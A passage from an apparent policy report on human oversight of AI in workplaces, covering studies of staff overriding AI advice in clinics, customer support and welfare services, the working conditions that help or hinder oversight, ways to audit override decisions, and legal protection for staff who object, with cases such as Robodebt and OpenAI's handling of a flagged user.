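The researchers also examined 1,000 cases in which the assistant raised a red alert, its most serious warning. A panel of experts rated about 92 per cent of the advice as safe and appropriate. The officers followed it fully in 19.5 per cent of cases, partly in 57.3 per cent and not at all in 23.2 per cent. The panel considered 72 per cent of these choices clinically unjustified.

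If the panel was right, the officers rejected a lot of good advice. But the panel reviewed the cases afterwards, without meeting the patients as the officers had. A study in Nigeria suggests that this difference matters a good deal.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 21 community health workers in two clinics in the city of Kano. For each of 660 patients, a health worker wrote a care plan, received comments from a large language model (LLM) and could then revise the plan. A physician also examined and treated the patient, and later judged both versions of the plan without being told which was which.

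The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient. Its advice on testing and prescriptions was about as likely to move a plan away from the physician's choices as towards them. Health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's. They had been trained to treat the advice as possibly flawed and to adopt only what they agreed with.

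The physicians saw little or no improvement overall. The revised plans included fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections, and they didn't help detect more disease. Yet academic doctors who read the notes for 59 selected patients clearly preferred the revised plans. The Kenyan panel also judged cases after the event, so it may likewise have overrated the assistant's advice and been too hard on the officers who ignored it.

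The health workers' own reports did not reliably show how well they were doing. They reported that the model had helped them provide better care for 95 per cent of patients, and they reported an error in only 0.5 per cent of cases. Having to explain each error in writing probably discouraged them from reporting more. In a survey at the end, more than half agreed that the model's feedback had contained errors.

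One weakness is that nobody treated patients according to these plans. The health workers knew this, and might have chosen more carefully if their choices had affected a patient's treatment.

### Generative AI in customer support

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, ran two large experiments on Taobao, its shopping platform. In early 2024 it randomly gave about half of 5,940 fairly new support staff an AI assistant that suggested what a customer's problem was and how to solve it. Staff could send the suggestion, edit it or ignore it. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that these staff used the suggestions in about 22 per cent of chats, mostly without editing them.

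On average, access to the assistant made staff slightly faster and raised customer ratings by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. It didn't change how many customers came back within three days with the same problem. Staff with poor ratings before the experiment gained most, but among the top-rated fifth, ratings fell and more customers came back.

The best staff were the least likely to use the suggestions and the most sceptical of them, so blind trust probably wasn't the cause. When they did use the suggestions, they spent more time away in other chats and replied more slowly. Ni and colleagues conclude that the tool disrupted a way of working that had served them well. The experiment can't show whether staff were right to ignore the other 78 per cent of suggestions, because no group had to send every suggestion.

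In the second experiment, in August 2024, an AI system handled some simple chats itself while an employee supervised. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,069 of these chats. An employee could take over at any time, and a monitoring algorithm also handed chats over when it detected a problem the AI couldn't solve or a customer getting frustrated. The table compares each group with similar chats that a person handled from the start.

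| What happened | Share of chats | Length of chat | Customers who came back within a week | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm detected a technical problem | 44% | 19% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Algorithm detected a frustrated customer | 9% | 41% longer | Up 6 points | Down 0.93 |
| Employee decided to take over | 12% | 10% longer | Down 3 points | Down 0.52 |
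| AI finished the chat alone | 35% | 65% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.86 |

Employees who stepped in on their own initiative did much better than those who were handed an already frustrated customer. Repeat contacts fell after they stepped in, though this might be chance, and showed no sign of the rise that followed the late handovers. Staff who took over late sent fewer messages and made less effort to find a solution. Wang and colleagues think this was because those staff saw little hope of rescuing the conversation.

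Alibaba randomised which employees supervised the AI but not when they took over. Employees may have taken over the chats that were easiest to resolve, and customers whom the algorithm flagged as frustrated may have had worse problems to begin with. The results therefore suggest that early intervention helps but don't prove how much.

The case for staff takeovers also depends on which outcome is measured. Customers disliked the chats that the AI finished alone, but they came back with the same problem no more often than customers served by a person. A manager would therefore want more takeovers if he or she looked only at ratings, but might see no reason for them from repeat contacts alone.

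### When staff can afford only a few overrides

An employee who sees that an override would help may still decide against it, perhaps because she wants to save her manager's patience for a more serious case or because there is no free place to offer. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) model this in *Budgeting Discretion* by giving a caseworker a fixed number of overrides to use over a fixed period.

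In the simplest version, two households arrive each day and there is one place to give. The rule assigns it to the household in greater need. Sometimes the other household would benefit more, and the caseworker can override the rule to give it the place. The gain is the difference between the two households' benefits.

She should override only if today's gain is at least as large as the value of keeping the override for later. If *V*(τ, k) is the most total welfare she can expect with τ days and k overrides left, the smallest gain worth an override is

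*V*(τ − 1, k) − *V*(τ − 1, k − 1)

The value of keeping an override is the difference in expected welfare between starting tomorrow with it and without it. Suppose a staff member has two days and one override left. There is a 50 per cent chance that the rule will be right tomorrow. If it is wrong, an override will gain 10 units of welfare on average. Keeping the override is worth 5 units, so she should use it today for a gain of 6 but not for a gain of 4.

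How often a staff member should override the AI depends on how unequal the gains from overriding are. Pokharel and colleagues prove that the size of the gains doesn't matter, because doubling every gain would also double the value of waiting. If a few cases are far more important than the rest, as in an intensive care unit, she should save her overrides for them. If most gains are similar, she should use her overrides early.

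The researchers compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis between 2008 and 2014. Caseworkers there placed households in either emergency shelter or transitional housing, which is more stable and much scarcer. The caseworkers had no algorithm at the time, so the researchers trained a small decision tree on the placements to reconstruct the caseworkers' usual rule and counted any departure from it as an override.

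When more people had recently left transitional housing, caseworkers were less likely to override the rule by sending a household to a shelter instead of housing. With about four more departures than usual in a week, the odds of such an override fell by 19 per cent. The odds of an override from shelter to housing rose by about 10 per cent, although that result was less certain. The overall override rate didn't change with the number of free places, but when more places were free, a larger share of overrides moved people into housing.

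The model would predict this if a free place makes an override easier. But as Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge, we would also expect it if staff simply fill empty rooms. Overrides were also more common on Mondays and at the start of the financial year, but staffing and backlogs could explain that. Since the "rule" is a reconstruction, some apparent overrides may be cases the decision tree got wrong. The data also don't include outcomes, so we can't tell whether the households did better.

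The study is still a warning to managers who judge staff by their override rates. A caseworker may depart from the rule less often because no places are free, or because she is saving her overrides for an emergency. A cap on overrides would give her a reason to leave smaller mistakes uncorrected.

### What separates good overrides from bad ones

The best-supported explanation for good overrides is that staff have relevant information the system lacks. Allegheny's staff could look at the records that the system had misread when calculating the faulty score, and the teams in Grimon and Mills's trial discussed circumstances that the score left out. But more information isn't enough. The Nigerian health workers had the patient in front of them and still did little better than chance at choosing advice. Most of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm, though they had the same reports as their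 more successful colleagues.

The skill of individual staff therefore matters too, mainly their ability to tell which extra facts are relevant. This ability seems to be specific to the task, and years of service predict it poorly. Physicians found errors in 64 per cent of the Nigerian health workers' original plans, which probably helps explain why these workers struggled to judge someone else's advice on the same patients.

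Feedback could plausibly improve staff overrides, but this is largely untested because none of these studies varied feedback separately. The Kenyan clinics already had regular audits and performance feedback, and the panel still disagreed with most of their officers' choices. Feedback can also mislead when it is incomplete. A bail judge hears about the released defendant who commits a violent crime but never learns which detained defendants would have behaved well. A benefits officer who wrongly stops a payment may hear nothing if the claimant gives up. She needs to know how a fair sample of her decisions turned out, including those that nobody complained about.

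An override is therefore easier to trust when the officer can name a fact that the system didn't have, such as the claimant's move to a refuge, than when she has looked at the same data and feels differently about the risk. An agency could ask staff to record which of these applies, and then check a random sample of each kind. That would cost less than a trial, and the agency would learn whether its own staff are more like Allegheny's screeners or the bail judges.

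## Which working conditions make oversight succeed or fail?

Skilled staff can oversee an AI system well only if their working conditions allow it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) cites a list by Sterz and colleagues of four things an effective overseer needs: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to see when she should, control over her own conduct (which exhaustion undermines) and the intention to do the job properly. Employers influence all four. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (Xie, Liu and He, 2026), a review of research on nurses and hospital software, concluded that digital competence helped nurses adapt but could not compensate for hard-to-use software, understaffing, weak training or unclear accountability.

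### Time per case

In workshops, Faas and colleagues gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 exam answers, which is under 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to check borderline answers, or the kinds of answer the AI tended to mark wrongly. The researchers recorded how participants experienced the task, so the workshops don't show which approach found more errors.

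Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models the effect of time with a formula from a 1946 US Navy report on search. If finding an error takes κ minutes on average, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ)

When κ is 5 minutes, a ten-minute review has an 86 per cent chance of finding an error, compared with 18 per cent for a one-minute review.

Suppose the benefits officer has five hours to review ninety flags. If she spends ten minutes on each of thirty, she finds 86 per cent of the errors in those thirty but only 29 per cent of all the errors. If she spends just over three minutes on each of the ninety, the formula predicts that she finds 49 per cent. The shorter reviews do better only because the formula assumes that she makes progress from the first second. If finding an error takes an eight-minute phone call, a three-minute review will miss it. A short time limit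 therefore most hinders the checks that staff can do and the system can't.

### Targets that penalise disagreement

Staff who phone a claimant look slow if their manager counts cleared cases, and a justified override looks like a mistake if the manager counts departures from the score. Two disputes about American health insurers suggest how such pressure might work, though much of the evidence comes from journalists and plaintiffs.

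Citing internal company documents, ProPublica reported in March 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A system called PxDx flagged claims where the treatment didn't match an approved diagnosis, and doctors could reject them in batches. Cigna disputed the account, saying that PxDx was simple sorting software, not AI, and that the reviews denied nobody care because they took place after treatment. A refused claim can still leave a patient with the bill. Patients sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of the case proceed.

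An average over batches doesn't show how long a doctor spent on any one claim, but nobody can read a medical file in about a second. If an error takes five minutes to find on average, Lijo's formula gives a reviewer with 1.2 seconds a 0.4 per cent chance of finding it.

STAT, a health news site, reported in November 2023 that naviHealth, part of UnitedHealth Group, told staff to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1 per cent of the length forecast by an algorithm called nH Predict. For a forecast of 20 days, that is less than five hours. A lawsuit filed that month alleges that the insurer used the algorithm in place of doctors' judgement. UnitedHealth replied that nH Predict was a guide for planning care and did not decide coverage. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes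 that the allegations are true, so the ruling is not evidence that they are.

A US Senate subcommittee found in October 2024 that UnitedHealthcare had refused 10.9 per cent of requests for post-hospital care in 2020 and 22.7 per cent in 2022. The figures don't show how much of the rise came from the algorithm or the target. But if STAT's account of the target is right, staff had little power to correct a forecast, even if company policy was to treat it as a guide.

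### Information, and the work of getting it

Allegheny's screeners could compensate for wrong scores partly because they could open the records behind those scores. An officer who sees only the score, or only the data that produced it, can do little more than repeat the calculation. Getting other information takes effort that the employer may not record.

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina introduced Sepsis Watch in 2018 to estimate which emergency patients were developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In a 2020 report, Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins write that its success depended heavily on nurses from the hospital's rapid response team, who watched the scores on a tablet and telephoned a doctor in the emergency department about patients at high risk. This reversed the usual hierarchy, because nurses were now suggesting diagnoses to doctors.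 So the nurses read the patient's chart before they rang, chose their moment and learnt how to phrase the warning so that a busy doctor would listen.

Elish and Watkins call this *repair work*, because the nurses were mending the disruption the system had caused to hospital routines. Little of it appeared in their formal role description. A manager who looked only at the call log might therefore decide that each nurse could cover twice as many patients, and so take away the time that made the calls useful. The study relied on interviews and observation, so it can explain how Sepsis Watch came to work but not how many patients it helped.

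### Authority to act

Staff who repair a system cannot make it succeed if they have no say in how the organisation uses it. *Stories from the Frontline* (Kang and Fox, 2022) is based on 20 months of research at an American airport where cleaners had to look after four floor-cleaning robots. The airport introduced the robots early in the pandemic, when it had sent most of its cleaners home and those who remained were already doing extra tasks. One cleaner complained that the robots added ten minutes to each routine.

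The airport's cleaning robots stalled, spilled water and nearly hit passengers. The cleaners concluded that the robots suited quiet places, and the machines were indeed designed for light foot traffic. But the airport's administrators kept them running during the day, partly to show passengers that the building was safe. A cleaner who found a stalled robot had to radio a shift manager, because only one or two managers had proper training. The manager with the most training did not understand five of the 14 tasks on his maintenance checklist. Cleaners asked for an app to redirect the robots, or for one person to look after them full-time.

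Training in spotting faults would not have solved the cleaners' main problem, because they had already spotted the most important fault. This was a single airport, though, and a stalled robot is much easier to notice than a wrong fraud score.

*From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) found a similar gap in interviews with 16 American workers, five of them in banks. Automated systems approved or refused loans, and the bankers had to explain the decisions to customers. The paper calls this *accountability-authority asymmetry*, in which a worker answers for a decision the system made. Doctors in the same study still made the final decision, so they need a way to check the system's advice. Bankers need reasons they can pass on to customers and an alternative to offer them.

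### Feedback

The robots' manufacturer updated their software remotely without telling the cleaning staff when it did so or how the robots' behaviour would change. Two shift managers believed robots had strayed from their routes just after such updates. One of them could not find out whether the manufacturer's technician had dealt with his reports, so he would park a faulty robot in a cupboard with a spare scrubber on top of the part that needed attention. If someone had moved the scrubber, he assumed the technician had visited.

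Feedback on individual decisions can also be one-sided, as it is for bail judges. The lawsuit against UnitedHealth alleges that patients win more than nine in ten of their appeals, but only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal. If that is right, a reviewer who hears only about appeals learns what happened after one refusal in 500. Those cases are unlikely to be typical, because patients with strong cases have more reason to appeal. These figures therefore don't show that nine in ten refusals were wrong, or that the patients who didn't appeal accepted the decision.

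### Feeling safe to disagree

*Psychological safety* is the shared belief that people in a team can question a decision or admit doubt without suffering for it. An officer whose team lacks it may ignore a wrong flag from an AI system instead of reporting it, so the system keeps producing wrong flags for her colleagues.

*Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* (Clej, Fizedean and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 nurses at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania, between January and March 2025. It sorted them into three groups by workload and wellbeing, then compared the groups' attitudes to AI. About 27 per cent tended to trust AI too much, 41 per cent had balanced trust and 32 per cent resisted it. The resistant nurses had the strongest intention to override alerts and the weakest sense of safety in their teams.

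They also had the most *alert fatigue*, the numbness that comes from seeing too many alerts. On a scale from 8 to 40, intention to override averaged 9.4 among nurses with low alert fatigue and 18.9 among those with high fatigue. Moral distress, the strain of knowing the right thing to do and feeling unable to do it, accounted for about a third of this link. That part of the link was weaker among nurses who felt safer in their teams.

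The survey measured intentions at one point in time, and Clej and colleagues had no logs of what the nurses did. Only a fifth of the nurses had received a formal introduction to the AI tools. Too many alerts may make nurses dismissive, but nurses who already distrust the alerts may also find them more tiring. A nurse who strongly intends to override an alert might be careless or right, as in the survey scenario where a risk score flags a stable patient as high-risk. Removing useless alerts still seems sensible because it would save nurses time even if it didn't change their attitudes.

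### Keeping the skill to disagree

Bainbridge warned in 1983 that automation deprives people of practice. A study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, suggests that skills can decline within months. Four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, then used it on some days and not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 examinations from before the AI arrived with 648 that the same 19 doctors later did without it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell by 6 percentage points, from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points). All the doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

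Lost skill may not explain the whole fall in detection. The study did not randomise patients between the two periods, and the later patients differed somewhat in age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for these differences and still found 31 per cent lower odds of detection. But Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that other differences may remain, and that the study did not report how long doctors took to withdraw the camera. Doctors who withdrew it faster when working without AI could have found fewer growths even if their skill was intact. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

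Zhou wants prospective trials to test the result. She mentions one possible mechanism: an earlier study found that doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when AI was marking it. In a combined analysis of 44 trials, doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of patients with AI and 36.7 per cent without it, so these concerns don't mean that hospitals should drop the AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that such trials may overstate the AI's benefit if some doctors' unaided performance had already declined, although Zhou thinks this is hard to judge without examining each trial.

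The Polish study tested doctors working without AI, so it didn't measure how well they catch what the AI misses. But a doctor who searches less thoroughly on her own will probably also catch fewer of the AI's misses. An agency can guard against a similar decline by having its officers regularly decide some claims without a score.

### Deciding before seeing the score

An officer can also read a claim file and record a provisional decision, with a reason, before she sees the AI's score. She then sees the score and keeps or changes her decision, and the system stores both versions. The agency can later see how often the score led her to correct a mistake and how often it led her to make one.

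In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that people followed wrong AI advice less often when the design made them think first, for instance by having them decide before they saw the advice. Participants least liked the designs that most reduced overreliance.

People who have already decided may hold on to a wrong answer too. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos and could revise their ratings after seeing an AI system's ratings, some of which the researchers had made wrong. The experts agreed less with the planted errors than with correct outputs, so they often recognised the errors. But they revised only 21 per cent of their ratings after a planted error and 17 per cent after a correct output. Some of the correct outputs presumably matched what the experts already thought, so the 17 per cent figure doesn't prove that they ignored good advice.

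Deciding first takes time. An agency might require it only where a mistake would do serious harm, such as stopping someone's entire income.

### Choosing which cases to check

An agency that cannot carefully review every case can rank cases by how likely an error is and how much harm it would do, then review the highest-ranked first. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) tested a ranking by suspicion on artificial scientific records, 15 per cent of which were wrong. Reviewing the most suspicious tenth of records found 64 per cent of the errors, compared with 10 per cent for a random tenth. The detection methods were worst at finding errors that looked plausible, and the same would probably be true in a benefits office.

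Reviewers therefore also need to check some cases that the AI has not flagged. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on American food-assistance payments. When staff reviewed only flagged cases, between 17 and 21 jurisdictions met a target for payment errors, depending on how many of the detectable errors the AI caught. When staff also carried out ordinary reviews of unflagged cases, 25 to 27 jurisdictions met the target. Ordinary review could find types of error that the AI could not detect.

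Checking a random sample of the remaining cases also lets the agency estimate the total number of errors. Suppose officers accept 10,000 outputs. Investigators examine the 500 riskiest and find 100 errors. They then examine a random 400 of the other 9,500 and find 4 errors, or 1 per cent. That suggests about 95 errors among the 9,500, and about 195 in total. If the agency had assumed the risky cases were typical, it would have estimated 2,000. The estimate of 195 is still rough because the random sample contained only 4 errors. The true number among the 9,500 could plausibly be between about 25 and 240.

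An agency would need much more evidence to stop checking altogether. Under a standard statistical rule that Lijo applies to this decision, it would have to check about 600 randomly chosen outputs and find no errors to be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 0.5 per cent.

### Planting errors

Bombs in luggage are so rare that most airport screeners will never see one. Many airports therefore use *threat image projection*, software that adds stored X-ray images of bombs, guns or knives to some images of passengers' bags (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). Many countries require it, and airports also use the results to identify screeners who miss too many of them. The added images sometimes look unrealistic, which may make the practice less useful.

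A benefits agency could do something similar. It would take an old claim whose correct outcome it knows, replace the AI's output with a wrong one, and put the claim in an officer's queue without marking it. After she decides, the software would show her that it was a test and whether she was right, and would prevent her decision from affecting any real claimant. The agency should also include old claims with correct outputs, because otherwise an officer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

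Test cases with planted errors give staff practice and quick feedback. One planted error a day would also keep errors from becoming so rare that officers stop expecting them. But officers can't phone a claimant about a test case, so the method only covers errors they could find in the file.

Planted errors may also be easier to catch than real ones. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), 12 AI models reviewed computer-chip designs. They missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 planted bugs in the same designs. This may be because a planted bug changed one visible symbol, while a real one sat among code that looked right. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) found a larger gap in software that checks AI answers to database questions. Some checks stopped every planted error of the kind they were designed to catch, and the others stopped 70 to 90 per cent,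 but the software stopped only 43.7 per cent of the wrong answers the AI produced itself.

Neither test had human reviewers, but *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) studied 917 programming students who worked with faulty AI-written code. Some faults were planted, while others arose naturally, often because the student's instructions were unclear. Students were more likely to fix planted faults than natural ones at the next attempt. But they already knew from automatic tests that the code failed, so the study compares how easily people repair the two kinds of fault, not how often they notice them.

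Detection rates also depend on which errors are planted. The *EduPanel* experts detected 29 per cent of planted errors that were two points off and 55 per cent of those that were four points off, so a test designer can raise the detection rate by planting bigger errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers for AI systems to find. The seven errors that every system missed were all made by deleting text. Officers may overlook missing text just as easily.

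Planted errors therefore probably overstate how many real errors staff catch, though this has not been established for frontline staff. Agencies can narrow the gap by planting copies of the system's real mistakes, including omissions. Even then, the results are better for tracking whether an office is improving than for measuring what share of errors it catches. Airports' use of such results might tempt managers to punish officers over them, which could make officers reluctant to admit doubt about real cases.

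### What an override rate leaves out

Officers with the same override rate can leave very different numbers of errors. Suppose two officers each review 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong, and each overrides 50, a rate of 5 per cent. The first overrides 40 wrong outputs and 10 correct ones, so she misses 10 errors and adds 10, leaving 20. The second overrides 5 wrong outputs and 45 correct ones, so she misses 45 errors and adds 45, leaving 90, compared with the 50 the system made alone.

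A change in the override rate is just as ambiguous. If the rate falls from 5 to 2 per cent, the system may have improved, or the officers may have run out of time or learnt that their manager dislikes overrides. An agency needs other measures to find out which explanation is right.

| Measure | How to obtain it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the system's errors that staff catch | Investigate random samples of accepted and overridden outputs | Needs many cases when errors are rare |
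| Share of correct outputs that staff reject | Use the same samples | Investigators can also be wrong |
| Changes of mind after seeing the score | Record decisions before and after | Slows staff down |
| Planted errors caught | Insert old cases with known answers | Probably flatters staff |
| Time per case | Use system logs | Rewards skimming if used alone |
| Harm to claimants | Follow up a sample, including people who did not appeal | Slow and expensive |

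Investigators should not be told what the officer decided or what the system recommended, so that they don't defer to either. The agency should break down the results by claimant group, since an average can hide selective adherence.

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, so an office can't show that its oversight works by counting reviews. They distinguish three increasingly demanding standards: staff take over when the system fails, staff detect its errors, or staff and the system together produce better results than either could alone. A benefits agency should say which of these it expects, because an officer who is ready to take over in a breakdown may still be poor at spotting a wrong score.

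Time savings also need to be weighed against errors. Lijo divides the minutes saved per case by the extra errors per case to get a *break-even cost*, the most time that correcting each extra error can take before the saving disappears. He applies this to an experiment in which management consultants did a task chosen because GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5 per cent of them were right. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it took 26.2 minutes, but only 60 per cent were right. The break-even cost was about 47 minutes per extra wrong answer.

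Suppose the benefits officer saves ten minutes per claim by skipping phone calls, but lets through two more errors in every 100 claims. That saves 500 minutes, or a little over eight hours, for each extra error. Correcting a wrongly stopped payment might take the agency less time than that, so skipping the calls could look worthwhile if the agency counts only staff time. The result changes if it also counts the weeks the claimant spends without money.

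## What happens to staff who object, and does the law protect them?

An officer who spots a mistaken flag may still fail to stop it, because her manager overrules her or because she keeps quiet to protect her job. The law does little to stop managers from overruling staff, and it protects the jobs of only some employees who speak up. In Australia's Robodebt scheme and at OpenAI, staff noticed a danger long before the public did but did not have the final say on how to respond.

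### Five years of warnings about Robodebt

From 2015, the Australian government compared what people on benefits had reported earning with annual pay data from the tax office, and demanded money back when the two didn't match. The scheme used simple arithmetic, not machine learning, to spread each person's annual pay evenly over the year. Suppose a student worked for 13 fortnights at $1,000 each and claimed benefits for the other 13. Averaging gives $500 for every fortnight, so the student's truthful reports of earning nothing look false. Michigan's MiDAS made the same kind of mistake with quarterly wages. Australian recipients had to prove they did not owe the money, and The Canberra Times reports that they often could not collect the evidence.

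In 2014, before the scheme started, Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the responsible department, raised reservations about the lack of testing, according to *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023). An anonymous former employee at one service centre, quoted by Riotact (2023), said that staff there had told their managers from the first day that averaging was unfair and illegal, and were very firmly advised not to raise the matter. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, took her warnings to the head of the department under her own name in 2017. She retired that July, believing that the government was "stealing" from vulnerable people.

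A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), later concluded that Taylor had been "absolutely correct in the points she made" (quoted in the Goulburn Post). It also found that the department's head had been uninterested in hearing about problems, whoever raised them (reported in The Northern Daily Leader). The inquiry made 57 recommendations.

Successful appeals did not stop the scheme either. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaged income did not prove a debt. The department kept averaging incomes and did not challenge his rulings, though a challenge might have led to a public decision on the whole method. The scheme ended only in 2020, after the Federal Court had found it unlawful in late 2019, according to the *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Deanna Amato,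 a claimant, brought the Federal Court case, and the government conceded it before trial.

By then the government had recovered more than $750 million from almost 400,000 people, according to The New Daily (2024), which also links the scheme to several suicides. In 2020 the government agreed to pay $1.8 billion in repayments and compensation. PS News reports that the government promised to repay 470,000 debts.

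When Taylor wrote to her department, Australia already had a law against reprisals, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 2013. It protects public servants who report wrongdoing, but not those who merely disagree with government policy. A stronger law might have encouraged more staff to speak, but it would not have made anyone act on what they said. Only someone with power over the department could have forced it to act, and the courts could not intervene until a claimant sued. The warnings later helped the Royal Commission as evidence of what managers had heard and when.

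### The account that OpenAI did not report

At OpenAI, a warning fairly quickly reached people who had the power to act on it. In June 2025 an automated system flagged a ChatGPT user who had described gun violence over several days and passed the posts to staff. About a dozen employees discussed whether to tell the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises reporting by the Wall Street Journal. The company banned the account but did not contact the police.

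In February 2026 the user, by then 18, allegedly killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting, a police spokesman confirmed (*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April.

The accounts differ on who decided against a report to the police. The Decoder attributes the decision to OpenAI's management, which would mean that managers overruled the staff who wanted to call the police. Fortune (2026) describes the employees themselves as making the decision, so those staff may instead have failed to persuade their colleagues. Either way, the company applied its own threshold, a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026) also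 reports the company's explanation that the messages did not meet its criteria.

In 2025 Canada's federal privacy law allowed a company to disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatened somebody's life, but no general Canadian law required a chatbot company to report a user's violent messages.

The public hears only about the flagged user who went on to kill, so it is easy to judge the decision too harshly in hindsight. Suppose staff review 1,000 accounts for violent messages in a year and two of the users are planning an attack. If the company reported all 1,000, it would send the police after 998 people who were writing fiction, joking or in distress. A legal duty to report could set the threshold instead of leaving it to the company, which could lose customers by reporting them. The employees who read the messages would still have to judge whether each case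 met the threshold.

An employee who disagreed with OpenAI's decision could have called the police herself, but she would have risked her job. Whether the law would protect someone in her position depends on where she works, what her job is and what she does about her concern.

### An overseer whom nobody may punish

The clearest protection for overseers is in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, on platform work. It covers companies such as Uber that organise paid work through an app or website and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. Under Article 10(2), the people a platform puts in charge of oversight must have the competence, training and authority to do it, "including for overriding automated decisions". The platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise treat them badly for doing this work.

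The protection usually covers the office employee who reviews the system's decisions about drivers and couriers, rather than the drivers and couriers themselves. If the system deactivates a driver's account after a run of low ratings and the employee restores it, the platform is not allowed to punish her for doing so. The system should not have deactivated the account on its own, because Article 10(5) requires a human to make any decision to suspend or end an account. That requirement would rule out deactivations like those for which the Dutch regulator fined Uber.

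The directive also connects the reviewer's work on individual cases to the system as a whole. At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how automated decisions affect workers, with their representatives involved. If this oversight finds that decisions have infringed somebody's rights, the platform must prevent a repeat, which may mean changing the system or switching it off. No such rule applied in Taylor's case in Australia, where managers could keep using the method after being told it was wrong.

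Article 26 of the AI Act has almost the same wording as the directive on competence, training and authority, but it has no clause against dismissal or discipline. A benefits officer who releases a flagged payment therefore depends on her contract and ordinary employment law for protection. An employee who restores couriers' accounts is better protected than one who restores people's rent money, which is odd. The difference probably has more to do with the laws' origins than with the risks, since the directive is a labour law and the AI Act is modelled on product safety law.

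Even on platforms, the protection depends on national legislation, which member states had until 2 December 2026 to adopt (Alvarado Caycho, 2026, *EU Platform Work Directive*). A directive binds governments, so an overseer at a private company generally cannot rely on Article 10(2) against her employer in a country that has missed the deadline. At most, she might be able to claim compensation from the state.

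She may also struggle to prove why she lost her job. A platform is unlikely to record that it dismissed her for overriding the system. It could say that she worked too slowly, which may be true if she rang the drivers before deciding.

### Reporting a breach of the law

An overseer can also complain about the system itself. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive requires employers with at least 50 workers to set up an internal reporting channel and respond within about three months. Employees may also go straight to a regulator. If an employer then dismisses an employee who reported a breach, it must prove that it had another reason. The directive partly makes up for the lack of a reporting channel in Article 26.

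These rules protect people who report that someone has broken the law. An officer who thinks a lawful fraud model is inaccurate, or who quietly overrides one of its flags, may have nothing to report. The protection is weaker still until Article 26 applies in December 2027, because an officer whose agency gives her no authority over its fraud model can't yet point to a breach of that article. She could still report a breach of data protection law, which the whistleblower directive also covers.

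California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of the companies that develop the most powerful AI models if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not retaliate if they tell the authorities or a manager about a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk". Large developers must also give them a way to report anonymously within the company and monthly updates on their report.

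The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An employee's concern about one user's threats would rarely meet that test, and the Tumbler Ridge attack would have fallen well short of it. California's general whistleblower law covers employees who report what they reasonably believe to be illegal, but a company with no duty to report a threat does not break the law by failing to report it.

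### What became of the American override bills

American legislators have tried to protect staff who override AI systems, mainly in healthcare. The *Right to Override Act*, which Senators Markey and Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Senate in October 2025, would let health professionals override an AI output whenever they judged this appropriate for the patient. Employers could not punish them for it, including through worse shifts, a lost promotion or a poor performance review. The Department of Labor could fine an employer up to $76,987 for a violation and up to $769,870 for a repeated one.

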